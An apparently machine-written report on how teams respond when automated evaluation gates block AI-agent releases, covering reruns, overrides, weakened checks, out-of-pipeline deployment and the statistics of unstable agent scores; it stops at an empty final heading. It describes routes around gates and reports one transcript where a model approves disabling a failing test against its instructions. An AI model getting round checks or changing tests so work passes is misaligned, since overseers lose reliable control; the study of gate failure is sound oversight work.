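# How developers respond when automated checks block the deployment of AI agents

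## Deployment gates and the choices open to a blocked team

A deployment gate is an automated check that stops a software change from being merged or released until someone acts. Software companies have used such gates for about two decades, mostly to catch code that does not build, fails its tests or contains a known security hole. More recently, some teams have used them for AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what steps to take and carries them out through tools, for instance by looking up an order or paying a refund. The gate runs the agent through test situations, scores what it does and blocks the release if the scores are too low.

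When a gate blocks an agent, the team may fix the agent, but it may also rerun the check, ask a manager for an exemption or lower the pass mark. How much protection the gate gives depends on how often teams choose each of these options, and under what conditions.

### From edit to verdict

Imagine a retailer whose customer-service agent answers messages, looks up orders and pays refunds. Its behaviour depends on the underlying language model and on the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The prompt has grown to four pages. A developer shortens it, and in doing so rewrites the paragraph on refunds. (A switch to a newer version of the model would follow the same path.)

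The developer edits a separate copy of the project's files and then proposes to merge the edit into the main copy, from which the retailer releases. On GitHub, a widely used host for software projects, this proposal is called a pull request. Every pull request triggers an automatic build and test on a shared server, a practice called continuous integration (CI). "CI/CD" adds continuous delivery or deployment, which automates the release as well. *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives customers a template for agents with five stages: source, build, evaluate, security scan and deploy.

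At the build stage, the server packages the files and runs ordinary tests, which compare the output of pieces of code with fixed answers. One test might confirm that the refund function rejects a negative amount. Sometimes a test is flaky, meaning it both passes and fails on the same unchanged code, perhaps because a network connection timed out. The shorter prompt passes this stage because the developer changed no code.

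The next step is the *evaluation*, or "eval", a set of test scenarios that the team runs on the agent and scores. *In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features* (2026) describes a tool, modeled on ordinary software testing, that shows the basic form. The tool takes a table of inputs and reference outputs, runs the agent on each input, and applies a configurable set of scorers. Suppose the retailer has 100 simulated conversations. In 80 of them the customer has a routine request, and in the other 20 the customer pushes for a refund that company policy forbids.

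A simple rule can score some of this, because the payment record shows whether the agent paid. It is harder to write a rule for whether the agent explained the policy correctly, so the team must have people read the transcript or give it to a second language model with a marking guide. The second method, called model-graded scoring or "LLM-as-a-judge", is cheap enough to run on every change, but it makes its own errors. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that judges built on one generation of models consistently passed runs that had failed. The errors they missed were mostly ones where an agent made a lasting change to a record, such as issuing a forbidden refund.

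Finally, the server compares the scores with thresholds. The retailer requires the agent to pass at least 72 of the 80 routine conversations and 19 of the 20 forbidden refunds. The new prompt scores 76 and 18, so the server blocks the change. This is a safety gate because it checks for unauthorised behaviour rather than speed or general quality. If the new prompt is really no worse than the old one, the retailer has a false block. It would have a missed fault if a prompt that gives money away had scored 19 and passed. AWS notes that loose thresholds produce false passes and tight ones delay legitimate work, and it advises teams to start from the agent's current performance and tighten from there.

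Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, works through a similar case in its teaching material. An insurer uses an AI coding agent, and someone trims the agent's instruction file to keep it under a page. The cuts include a line telling the agent not to log the full contents of responses, and the agent then writes a customer's name and phone number into a log. Four of the five checks on that task still pass, including the insurer's own privacy script. The fifth fails, which causes the merge check to fail, and the line goes back in. The gate works as intended here, but the example was written to teach people to use gates and involves no time pressure.

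### What makes a check a gate

One setting determines whether a test can block a merge or only report a result. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, when a team marks a check as a required status check, collaborators cannot merge until its status is "successful", "skipped" or "neutral". If the team does not require it, the check is advisory. It can still run and report a failure, but anyone with the right to merge may go ahead.

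Some gates set the consequence of failure separately for each metric. In *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a release gate for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, the team assigns each metric one of three modes. A failed "observe" metric is reported but does not affect the decision, a failed "review" metric sends the case to a person, and a failed "block" metric stops it. Critical findings on a fixed list, such as leaked personal data, block regardless of the mode the team has chosen.

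### Pipeline gates and release thresholds

The retailer's check is a *pipeline gate*, which a product team runs on every change to one product. Companies that train AI models also set *release thresholds*, which apply to a whole model before release. This difference follows the distinction in *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) between product-level evaluation, which covers the complete system in its context of use, and model-level evaluation, which covers only the model's capabilities.

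Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a pipeline gate in unusual detail. It guarded a marketing assistant made of eight specialised agents, then in internal use before launch, and ran on every merge to the main copy. Five scores fed the verdict:

- at least 80% of test cases completed without a fault
- at least 90% of multi-turn research tests with the context intact
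- 95% of responses within 15 seconds
- at least 95% of safety tests passed
- sources cited in at least 80% of the answers that needed them

If every score met its threshold, the verdict was "promote". A score below 70% of its threshold meant "rollback", an immediate rejection. Any other result meant "hold", which passed the decision to the engineers. The median run took just under seven minutes.

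Release thresholds involve little automation. A developer decides in advance what level of dangerous capability or misbehaviour would be unacceptable, often in a published safety framework, and tests the finished model against it. The people with authority to release the model then review the results, and may have to weigh conflicting evidence. These decisions are infrequent and mostly made in private. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers have become more open about external releases, but that far less is known about how they decide to deploy a model inside their own company.

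Researchers studying developers' behaviour can usually get more data from pipeline gates than from release thresholds, because a busy gate can produce thousands of comparable verdicts, each with a time and a name attached. A release threshold produces one decision per model, and outsiders usually see only the part that the developer publishes.

### Six responses and the traces they leave

With 18 refusals out of 20, the retailer's team has six options.

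| Response | At the retailer | Trace in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the change | Rewrite the refund paragraph until the agent refuses reliably | A new version of the change, followed by a pass |
| Withdraw it | Keep the old prompt | A closed proposal, or one that nobody touches again |
| Rerun the check | Run the same conversations on the same prompt and hope for 19 | Two or more verdicts on one version |
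| Override the block | Have someone with special rights merge it anyway | A merge with a failed check beside it, sometimes with a name and a reason |
| Weaken the check | Accept 18, delete the two awkward conversations, or make the check advisory | An edit to the tests or settings, often stored apart from the change |
| Deploy by an uncovered route | Paste the new prompt straight into the live system | Nothing in the check's own log |

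Weakening a check includes suppression, a lasting instruction to ignore one particular finding. An override lets one change through, while weakening a check also affects every later change. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) draws a similar distinction between patches and reruns, on the one hand, and changes to gates and deployment policies, on the other. The paper applies it to AI agents that work inside CI systems, but it fits human developers just as well. Every publicly documented system the paper examines limits the agent to patches, reruns and similar actions unless a human approves.

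Reruns are the easiest response to count, because the version of the change stays the same while the check's result varies. But counting them doesn't distinguish a developer who sensibly reruns a check after a network failure from one who keeps rerunning test conversations about refunds until the agent passes by chance.

Whether a developer can override a blocked check depends heavily on their access rights. By default, GitHub exempts a project's administrators from its protection rules, though a team can switch the exemption off. In a small company where every developer is an administrator, anyone on the team can therefore bypass a "required" check under the default settings. The logs can also show a pass when no evaluation ran. A skipped check satisfies the requirement, so a rule that skips the evaluation for certain files lets those files through. Anyone with write access can also set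 a check's status by hand, unless the team has tied that check to a particular app.

It can be hard to tell from scores alone whether a team improved the agent or weakened the check. In Maiorano's log, the first two runs received a rollback verdict because the assistant cited sources in only 50% of the answers that needed them. In the third run, with the same number of tests, the figure was 100%. The assistant may have improved, or the script may have changed how it recognises a citation. The table of runs lists scores and verdicts but not the work done between runs. When Maiorano recalculated all 38 verdicts without the citation measure, every run passed, so a single edit to the settings would have removed both blocks.

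Records are poorest when a blocked team withdraws its proposal or deploys by a route the checks do not cover. A team that abandons a proposal may have accepted the verdict or only lost interest. A deployment outside the pipeline is invisible unless someone compares the live system with the record of approved changes. *The State of Agent DLC 2026* (Harness, 2026), a survey of 700 engineers and engineering leaders commissioned by a vendor of software-delivery tools, found that organisations put on average 53% of their agent-related changes through a standard pipeline. That leaves ample opportunity to deploy outside one, but the figure does not measure how often teams did so because a check had blocked them.

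### Direct evidence on teams behind AI evaluations

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have followed teams after an automated evaluation blocked their AI agent and counted what they did next. Maiorano's record comes closest. It contains 36 promotions and two rollbacks but no holds, which would have been the most informative cases because "hold" was the only verdict that called for human judgement.

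Interviews give more direct evidence of how developers respond, but mostly from teams without a deployment gate. Van der Maden and colleagues spoke to 19 people who build products on language models, and 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into action. One, who worked on case-management software at a large company, had asked whether colleagues would pull the product if its scores were bad, and got no answer. Another described what happens when problems surface late in development: "Nope! We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." These evaluations were in effect advisory, so the quotations show how some teams treat failures they are free to ignore. That is a reason to want gates, but only weak evidence of how teams respond when a gate blocks them.

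For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do or work closely with red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. Testing often came after development was complete, when any serious finding meant expensive rework. One tester recalled that by the fifth day of an exercise the boss was hinting that the defenders should win. Another, who worked on a virtual try-on app, described a good deal of pressure after early results fell below the standard for release on Apple's App Store. Managers could pressure the testers in these cases because people did the testing. With an automated check, similar pressure would presumably fall on whoever controls the threshold.

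Surveys mostly record whether checks exist and whether people trust them. In Harness's sample, 19% had a gate that automatically blocks every bad agent release. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that 5% of the 157 enterprises it covered fully trust automated evaluation. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 15 of the 20 teams studied in depth had no benchmark set (a curated list of tasks with expected outputs). Such teams have few automated checks that an agent could fail.

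*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) also provides some evidence about AI models in the role of colleague. In one transcript, a simulated release owner presses Claude Opus 5.5 to approve switching off a failing test. The model refuses, then approves an edit that disables only the failing line, although its instructions forbade changes to tests. Retreating from a broad exemption to a small one seems very human, but the transcript covers only one run of one model.

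The large behavioural datasets cover builds, tests and security scanners for ordinary software. It is reasonable to apply them to pipeline gates on agents, because many of the same developers are involved and the mechanism can be identical. Anthropic's example, for instance, runs its evaluations as an ordinary GitHub check. The analogy is weakest on repair. A build error usually points to a line of code, whereas one of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees described getting a score of 4.6 out of ten with no indication of the cause. If agent failures are harder to repair, developers should choose responses that take less effort more often than they do with ordinary tests. They should be especially tempted to rerun the evaluation, because an unchanged agent's score can vary between runs.

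It is less clear how the stakes affect developers' behavior. A broken build annoys the developer's colleagues within the hour, while an agent that leaks personal data harms customers the developer never meets. This difference could make a team more careful or make the failure easier to discount. The software data are a much poorer guide to decisions about release thresholds, because a few senior people make those decisions, they make them rarely, and the decisions have commercial and public consequences that ordinary builds don't.

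## How often checks are installed, used and obeyed

A team can have an automated check that has never run, or one that runs every night while nobody acts on the results. The retailer's project, for example, might contain a settings file for the refund evaluation, but the server might not run it on each new prompt, or the team might go ahead with a release despite a score of 18 out of 20. Most studies examine only whether checks are installed, whether they run, or whether teams act on the results. They usually examine installation, because outsiders can read a project's settings more easily than its decisions.

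### Configured checks that never run

*Continuous integration in a social-coding world* (Vasilescu, van Schuylenburg and colleagues, 2015) examined how 223 large, active projects were using Travis CI in March 2014. Travis CI, a commercial service that builds and tests projects hosted on GitHub, was for years the most popular service of its kind. It had a record of 206 of the projects (92%), which the researchers took to mean that those projects had configured it. But 93 of the 206 (45%) had no recorded builds, so the check had run in 113 projects, about half the sample.

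The real gap may be smaller, because the study counted only Travis CI builds. Some projects with no Travis CI builds may have tested their code elsewhere, such as on their own build server with a program like Jenkins. The gap was widest among Java projects, which Travis CI began to support a year later than Ruby projects. Nearly 70% of the configured Java projects had no builds. Inactivity doesn't explain the gap, because every project in the sample had at least ten contributors and at least ten changes in the previous month.

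When the check ran, it often failed. In the median project, 79.5% of builds passed for changes pushed directly, and 75.9% passed for pull requests. A team that required the check to pass before merging could expect about a quarter of builds on proposed changes to fail. However, direct pushes were more common than pull requests in these projects. The build for a direct push starts after the code has reached the shared repository, so a failure can alert developers to a fault but can't keep it out.

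### Builds that stay broken

Practitioners use the term "CI theater" when a project has the tools of continuous integration without the habits that make them useful. In *Continuous Integration Theater*, Felidré, Furtado and colleagues (2019) looked for four signs of it in 1,270 open-source projects on Travis CI, using data on 534,417 builds.

| Sign | Definition | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Rare commits | Fewer than 2.36 commits per weekday to the main copy | 748 projects, about 60% |
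| Poor test coverage | A low share of code lines that the tests execute, with no fixed cut-off | Average of 79% in the 51 projects with data; the lowest had 4% |
| Builds left broken | A broken build that took more than four days to fix | At least one in 85% of projects |
| Slow builds | Longer than the customary ten minutes | Uncommon; 43 projects broke the rule |

The figure for rare commits is weak evidence because the cut-off of 2.36 is the sample's average, so many projects were bound to fall below it. A small project with one commit a day may well be integrating all its work.

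Low coverage is more serious, because a passing build is almost no evidence that code the tests never run works. The 51 projects with data had all signed up to a service that tracks coverage, so their developers probably cared about it more than most. An evaluation of an AI agent can have the same weakness. If none of the retailer's 100 conversations includes a customer who asks for someone else's address, the agent can pass every time and still give out other customers' addresses.

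The evidence on broken builds comes closest to showing that developers ignore failures. The 85% figure counts every project with at least one slow repair, and the projects averaged about 420 builds each, so it is weaker evidence of neglect than it sounds. Very small projects, with under 1,000 lines of code, took the longest to repair, at an average of 40 days. In a volunteer's side project, a delay that long may only mean that nobody was working on it. Larger projects had fewer long breakages, which suggests that developers attend to failures when other people depend on the build.

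The study does not separate required checks from advisory ones. A required check should keep most faults out of the main copy, so a main copy that stays broken for days suggests that the check ran too late to block the change, or that something outside the project changed. The finding is therefore better evidence about advisory checks than about required ones.

### Why projects drop a CI service

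In early research, developers' reported reasons for avoiding or dropping automated checks concerned effort rather than unwelcome results. Hilton and colleagues (2016) studied 34,544 GitHub projects and found that a large share did not use continuous integration (CI), often because developers had little experience with it or found it hard to set up. Widder and colleagues (2019) studied why projects leave Travis CI, a CI service, and found complaints about configuration, slow builds and troubleshooting. Both summaries come from *A Large-Scale Longitudinal Study of Multi-CI Service Adoption* (Ghaleb and Bin-Thalab, 2026). Some developers may also have removed checks that kept finding their mistakes, but few would volunteer that reason.

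Ghaleb and Bin-Thalab tracked the configuration files of eight CI services through the history of 135,227 repositories, each of which had adopted at least one of the services. They counted a project as having abandoned a service if its repository once contained that service's configuration file but no longer does.

By this measure, about a third of the projects that had adopted Travis CI abandoned it (17,893 of 54,947). Most departures came around 2020, when Travis CI moved to a paid model and withdrew free access for open-source projects. Departures rose from 1,625 in 2019 to 5,306 in 2021. About two-thirds of the projects that left (66.3%) kept testing by switching to another service at around the same time, and 93% of those chose GitHub Actions, the service built into GitHub.

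The evidence that price drove projects away from Travis CI is the timing of their departure. The researchers read 2,248 commit messages that seemed to give a reason for a change in CI settings, and found that developers mentioned time limits and memory but never billing. GitHub Actions had also launched in 2019, so many projects might have moved even if Travis CI had stayed free.

The remaining third of the projects that left Travis CI, about 6,000, had no observed replacement. They make up 11% of all the projects that had adopted it. This probably overstates how many gave up testing. A replacement counts only if it arrived between 180 days before and 365 days after the last change to the old service's file, so a project that switched and then deleted its Travis CI file a year later could appear to have left CI. Some projects might also have moved to a service other than the eight studied.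 For GitHub Actions, the abandonment rate was 6.6%, and almost none of the projects that left had a replacement. Developers on some of these projects may have disliked the checks, but file histories can't show how many.

A check can also stop running without anyone removing it. Ghaleb and Bin-Thalab call a service obsolete if its configuration file has not changed for more than a year while work on the project continues, and they found 4,020 such Travis CI files. Some may still work because they needed no changes. But some probably no longer start builds now that free access to Travis CI has ended, and anyone who looked only at the configuration files would still count those projects as tested.

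Checks need regular maintenance. Among changes whose commit messages gave a relevant reason or recorded a routine fix, 21% repaired something unreliable and 14.5% responded to a supplier retiring a component. Only about 11% recorded a decision to adopt, add, switch or drop a service. A check can therefore stop working if nobody maintains it, even if everyone on the team supports testing.

### Failed checks and merge decisions

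The evidence so far reveals little about whether a failed check stops a change. The best large dataset on this comes from pull requests written by coding agents, AI systems that propose code changes to a project. Here the agents are contributors, and the project's ordinary checks test their code. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, studied 33,596 of these pull requests from five agents, in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The projects merged 71.5% of them.

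The researchers counted the failed checks on the final version of each pull request. Merged pull requests clustered near zero failures, while unmerged ones more often had several. They measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which compares every merged pull request with every unmerged one. The share of pairs in which the unmerged request had more failed checks was 24 percentage points higher than the share in which the merged request had more.

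They also fitted a logistic regression, which relates each characteristic of a pull request to the odds that the project merges it (the probability of a merge divided by the probability of no merge). The coefficient for failed checks was −0.158. Since e^−0.158 is about 0.85, each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge.

Each additional failed check has a modest effect on the probability of a merge. A pull request with the average 71.5% chance of being merged has odds of about 2.5 to 1. One more failed check lowers the odds to about 2.1 to 1, a 68% chance, and a total of five more would lower the chance to 53%. If every check were required and nobody could override it, a single failure would reduce the chance to zero.

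The small effect may mean that many of the checks were advisory. It may also come partly from the model, which assumes that the tenth failure lowers the odds of merging by the same proportion as the first. Such a model can't represent a gate, where a single failure blocks the merge. The clustering of merged pull requests near zero failures is therefore better evidence than the 15% figure that checks block merges.

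Neither result shows that the failed checks caused the rejections. Poor code can fail a test and also be rejected by a reviewer who never looks at the test. The maintainer's decision could also affect the check results, if developers repair the changes a maintainer wants until they pass and leave unwanted ones failing. Because the study counted failures on the final version, a repaired pull request looks the same as one that passed the first time.

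The regression is also weak because it includes only five characteristics: failed checks, lines changed, files changed, review comments and revisions. It does not control for which agent wrote the change or which project received it. Projects merged 83% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex but only 43% of those from GitHub's Copilot. If Copilot's pull requests tended to go to projects with more checks, part of the apparent effect of failed checks would be due to differences between agents or projects.

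The researchers also sampled 600 rejected pull requests, 562 of which were still accessible, and coded the main reason for each rejection. They attributed 99, about one in six, to failed builds or tests. Another 228 had closed without any meaningful human involvement, and 142 duplicated other work. A failed check may have contributed to some of the 228, since a reviewer with a long queue has good reason to skip a pull request that is already failing.

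It is also easy for maintainers to be strict with a coding agent, because rejecting its work doesn't disappoint a colleague and usually doesn't make them miss a deadline. Teams that have spent a month on their own AI agent will probably be less willing to let a failed check stop its deployment.

### Automated evaluations of AI agents

For AI agents, too, it is easier to find out whether tests exist than whether they block anything. For *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) inspected the files of 157 open-source agent projects. They found conventional tests in 87% of the projects, tests related to security or safety in 61%, and some kind of evaluation, benchmark or adversarial exercise in half.

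Only eight projects (5%) had tests aimed at adversarial input such as prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file steers the agent away from what its user wants. Most of the projects studied could therefore require every test they have to pass before deployment and still have no check against that kind of attack. The study recorded which tests were present, not whether anyone ran them, so its figures are comparable to the 92% of projects that had configured Travis CI.

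Surveys of whether teams run evaluations depend on what respondents choose to report. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* surveyed 1,340 people in late 2025 and found that 52% of organisations ran evaluations on test sets before deployment and 37% evaluated agents in live use. Among those with agents in production, 23% did no evaluation. LangChain sells tools for building and evaluating agents, and its audience is probably keener on evaluation than most, so the true rates of evaluation may be lower.

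Even where automated evaluation exists, people often make the decision. Pan and colleagues asked practitioners with deployed or pilot agents how they evaluated them. Of the 31 who answered, 74% had people check the outputs, 52% used a second model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. In the study's interviews, every team with a model judge also used human review. Some had the judge rate its confidence in each answer, then sent the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest to experts. For these teams, the score determines which answers a person reads but doesn't directly determine whether the agent ships.

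In three of the 20 cases Pan and colleagues studied, agents that could change live systems first worked in an isolated copy, and their changes had to pass rule-based checks before going any further. Those checks test what an agent produces on a particular task, whereas a deployment gate tests a new version of the agent.

Some evaluations run at a time when they can't easily stop a change. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a benchmark for coding agents that runs in a CI pipeline nightly, weekly or when a researcher starts it. The pipeline compares the new results with an earlier run's and reports anything that got worse. This helps find regressions, but by the time a nightly run finishes, the day's changes may already be in the main branch. The benchmark can act as a gate only if the team makes each release wait for the report.

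Lack of trust helps explain why teams hesitate to let an evaluation decide whether a release goes ahead. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 61 people who evaluate text-generating systems, in which 54% favoured using as many metrics as possible but 71% trusted manual inspection more than automated methods. Adding a score that can stop a release is harder than adding one to a dashboard where nothing depends on it, because someone has to defend the threshold.

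Harness's 19% is the survey figure that comes closest to measuring actual blocking. It counts only gates that stop every bad agent release, so a team that blocks only the most serious failures might well have answered no.

In a later VentureBeat survey of 140 respondents in August 2026, 27% already allowed some low-risk agents to deploy changes without human validation, 20% were working towards it and 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). These figures show how many organisations treat a passed check as enough to deploy, not how many let a failed check block deployment. A bank that requires both a passing evaluation and a manager's signature would count among those that insist on human review, even though it has a strict gate. A company that deploys automatically after a pass might still let engineers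 push a failed version through by hand.

Opinion on automatic deployment also seems unsettled. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, the share that allowed it or were building towards it fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The two surveys drew on separate groups of volunteers, so part of the fall may reflect who answered. Caution does have some basis. Of the August respondents whose organisations evaluate agents before deployment, 61% had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass and then cause a failure that reached customers. This is a good reason to keep a person involved after a pass, but a much weaker reason to ignore a failed check, because a check that misses many faults can still be right about the ones it finds.

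### Predicting gates that exist on paper

On this evidence, many organisations that say they have a safety gate for their AI agents probably have one that does not run on every release or cannot block a release. No study has measured the share directly. The Travis CI data suggest how many gates may not run, since nearly half of the configured projects had no builds, even though the service was free to them and its settings file was typically about 16 lines long. An agent evaluation takes far more work to set up, because someone has to write the scenarios and decide what counts as a pass, and someone also has to pay for the model calls each time it runs.

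The gap may be smaller for companies, because some of the idle Travis CI projects were probably testing elsewhere, and a company that promises customers a safety gate has more reason to keep it working than a volunteer project does. Perhaps a fifth to a half of the gates that companies describe have no result for the version now in use. That range is a guess, and an audit of a few dozen companies could easily show it to be wrong.

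The second part of the gap is between running an evaluation and letting it block a release. LangChain's 52% and Harness's 19% together suggest that fewer than half of the teams that evaluate agents before deployment let the result stop every bad release. The comparison is rough because the two surveys reached different people and asked different questions. The same company is likely to require ordinary code tests to pass but only report the results of agent evaluations. Developers are used to code tests, and the results of those tests are easier to defend.

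Most checks that exist only on paper will probably come about without anyone deciding against safety. When Travis CI changed its terms, thousands of projects lost free testing at once, and those that did nothing still had their settings files after the testing stopped. Agent evaluations also depend on outside suppliers. If a provider raises its prices or retires the model that a team uses as a judge, the evaluation may stop running or run less often, while the company's description of its safety process stays the same.

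An auditor could find many of these cases by asking for the verdict on the exact version now in use and the date of the last block. Ordinary builds fail about a fifth to a quarter of the time, so a team that has released dozens of versions of an agent without a block should be able to show that its gate can block one. A long period without blocks doesn't prove that a team has a paper gate, since Maiorano's gate rejected nothing after its second run.

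## Why checks on AI agents give unstable verdicts

Suppose the retailer's safety gate runs on every release and can stop one. With the new prompt, the agent refused 18 of the 20 forbidden refunds, but it needed 19 to pass. Rerunning the same conversations with the same prompt might well give a different score. An agent that refuses 95% of the time scores 18 or lower in about 26% of runs, and one that refuses 85% of the time scores at least 19 in about 18% of runs. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence about which of these agents the retailer has.

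### Five sources of variation

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, liken agent tests to flaky tests. They note that when a run fails, developers may be unable to tell whether the cause is a real defect, an unlucky sample, a problem in the environment or a mixture of these.

The causes of ordinary flaky tests are better understood. In *Understanding Flaky Tests* (Eck, Palomba and colleagues, 2019), 21 Mozilla developers classified the causes of 200 flaky tests they had fixed. They could give several causes for one test, and gave 234 answers in total. The most common were concurrency (61), where parts of a program run at once and finish in an unpredictable order, and failure to wait for a slow resource such as a remote server (52). The mix depends on the software. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) found that, in tests language models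 wrote for database systems, the most common cause was relying on an order of results that the database does not guarantee, which was absent from the Mozilla sample.

Random numbers accounted for only three of Mozilla's 234 causes, and the developers found them easy to fix. In an AI agent, randomness is part of normal operation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally picking each at random from a set of likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely token, but rounding differences on the server can still change the choice.

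Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much lowering the temperature helps, using 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 real software problems. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. The standard deviation between runs was 1.0 percentage point at both settings, so lowering the temperature reduced the agent's successes by about a third without making its score steadier.

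Small differences between runs grow when an agent takes many steps. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature 0 whose first 93 tokens were identical. One then proposed to "search" for a piece of code and looked in a single file, while the other proposed to "check" the source and looked through a whole directory. The first put its repair in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded. Among flaky tests, the most similar are those with concurrency problems, where a tiny difference in timing can also decide the result. Mozilla's developers usually fixed those by making the program wait or by locking a shared resource, but there is no equivalent way to lock an agent's choice of next step.

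Repeated runs of an agent have more chances to diverge when a task has more steps. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in real business applications, found the most variation on tasks that span several applications. However, one weak model was consistent on an expense-reimbursement task, scoring 0.10 in all three of its runs.

External services are the source of instability most familiar from ordinary testing. If the retailer's order system responds slowly, the agent may time out and fail a conversation it would normally pass. Mozilla's developers fixed 86% of their waiting problems by adding an instruction to wait, and an agent team can do the same or replace the service with a fixed copy. But an outage can also expose a real fault that the gate should catch, such as an agent paying a refund because it could not look up the order.

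In one late run of the release gate in Maiorano's study, 95% of responses arrived within 14.6 seconds, just inside the 15-second limit. The gate's verdict was "promote", but slightly slower responses could have changed it to "hold" with no change to the agent.

The grading model also adds variation. Repeating the whole test three times in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test bed for agents that work with images and tools, gave standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points for two models. Grading one fixed set of transcripts three times gave 0.95 and 0.8, so the grading model alone varied about as much as the whole test. In *AgentLens*, by contrast, 60.5% of the variation in the overall score came from whether the agent reached a formally verified final state.

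The closest match among the causes of flaky tests is what Eck and colleagues call a too restrictive range, in which a test rejects some valid results. It accounted for 40 of the 234 causes. Developers rated it among the easiest to fix, because they could usually correct or widen the range. A marking guide is harder to correct when people disagree about the right mark. Maiorano had two people judge 60 of the assistant's responses without seeing the gate's verdicts, and they agreed on 83%. A model judge agreed with one of them on 80% and with the other on 73%.

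Finally, a company that supplies a model may update it without notice. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, gives the hypothetical example of a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday. Mozilla's developers had a milder version of this problem, one of the ten cases of platform dependency, when a cloud service assigned their tests to machines with different characteristics. A flaky test usually varies around a stable average, whereas a model update moves the average. Runs on the same afternoon may give similar results that all differ from last week's, and the gate will then count the difference against whichever change the developer proposed that day.

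### Measured variation between runs

Several of these papers repeated an evaluation without changing the agent. Two more provide useful data. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) sent harmful requests to four small models and recorded whether each model refused, partly complied or fully complied.

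| Source | What was repeated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Ten runs of 500 coding tasks in each of 12 configurations | Best and worst runs 2.2 to 6.0 points apart |
| *ORAgentBench* | Three runs of 107 tasks | 47 tasks solved at least once, 14 every time |
| *AgentLens* | Five runs of 32 test points | 15 always passed, one always failed, 16 did both |
| Larsen | 876 requests under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed | 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model |

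The overall score can be steady even when individual verdicts are not. In *AgentLens*, half of the test points were flaky, but the overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale because most of the changes cancelled out. This averaging helps gates that require a certain total score, but not those that block on any single critical failure, as safety gates often do.

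Scores on small test suites also vary more than scores on these benchmarks. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a spread of 1.0 to 1.8 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 3 to 6 points on 50 similar ones. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that even with 500 tasks, a team needs about nine full runs of each agent to reliably detect a two-point improvement, and 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

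Some of the figures probably overstate the problem for a good current agent. *AgentLens* used a middling model so that the variation would show. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the stronger model was more consistent. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt and 49.1% on all five attempts, while DeepSWE-preview, with different supporting software, solved 34.4% and 15.5%. But teams tend to give stronger agents harder work, which could bring the variation back.

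Larsen's results come from models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind most commercial agents. Combining results from different temperatures also inflates the headline figure. At temperature 0 alone, 5% to 12% of requests received more than one label, and part of that was noise from the judge. The finding that instability varied by type of request is more likely to apply to other agents. By Larsen's measure, 89% of requests for copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. The retailer's least stable verdicts will probably be on cases where the policy itself is unclear, such as a customer whose parcel arrived the day after the refund period ended.

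### The error rates of a 50-scenario gate

Consider a gate that runs 50 scenarios once each and requires 45 passes. Call an agent sound if its true pass rate is 95%, and unsound if it is 85%. Assume for now that the scenarios are independent and equally difficult. The probability that a sound agent fails exactly k of them is then

C(50, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(50−k),

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k scenarios from 50. The gate blocks an agent with six or more failures. Adding up the probabilities for zero to five failures gives 96.2%, so the gate blocks a sound agent 3.8% of the time. The same sum with a failure rate of 15% gives 21.9%, which is the chance that an unsound agent gets through.

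These error rates are tolerable for one suite, but a team may have separate suites for areas such as refunds, privacy and tone, and require all of them to pass. With 20 such suites, a sound agent passes them all with probability 0.962^20, or 46%, so the gate wrongly blocks it 54% of the time.

The team could lower the pass mark from 45 to 43. That cuts the chance of blocking a sound agent across the 20 suites from 54% to about 6%, but an unsound agent then passes the suite that tests its weakness 52% of the time. More runs per suite reduce both error rates. With 200 runs per suite and a pass mark of 180, the gate blocks a sound agent about 2% of the time across all 20 suites and passes an unsound one on the relevant suite less than 3% of the time, but each release needs 4,000 runs instead of 1,000.

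A small test suite is enough to detect large faults. An agent with a true pass rate of 70% has less than one chance in a thousand of passing at least 45 of 50 scenarios. Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, removed key safety rules from the prompt of a system that handles support tickets and tested it on 60 tickets from each of two datasets. The share of responses that complied with policy fell by 97 percentage points on one dataset and 93 on the other, so the gate was very unlikely to miss the change. Noise matters most when a change makes the agent only slightly worse, as shortening the prompt might.

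### What a block says about the agent

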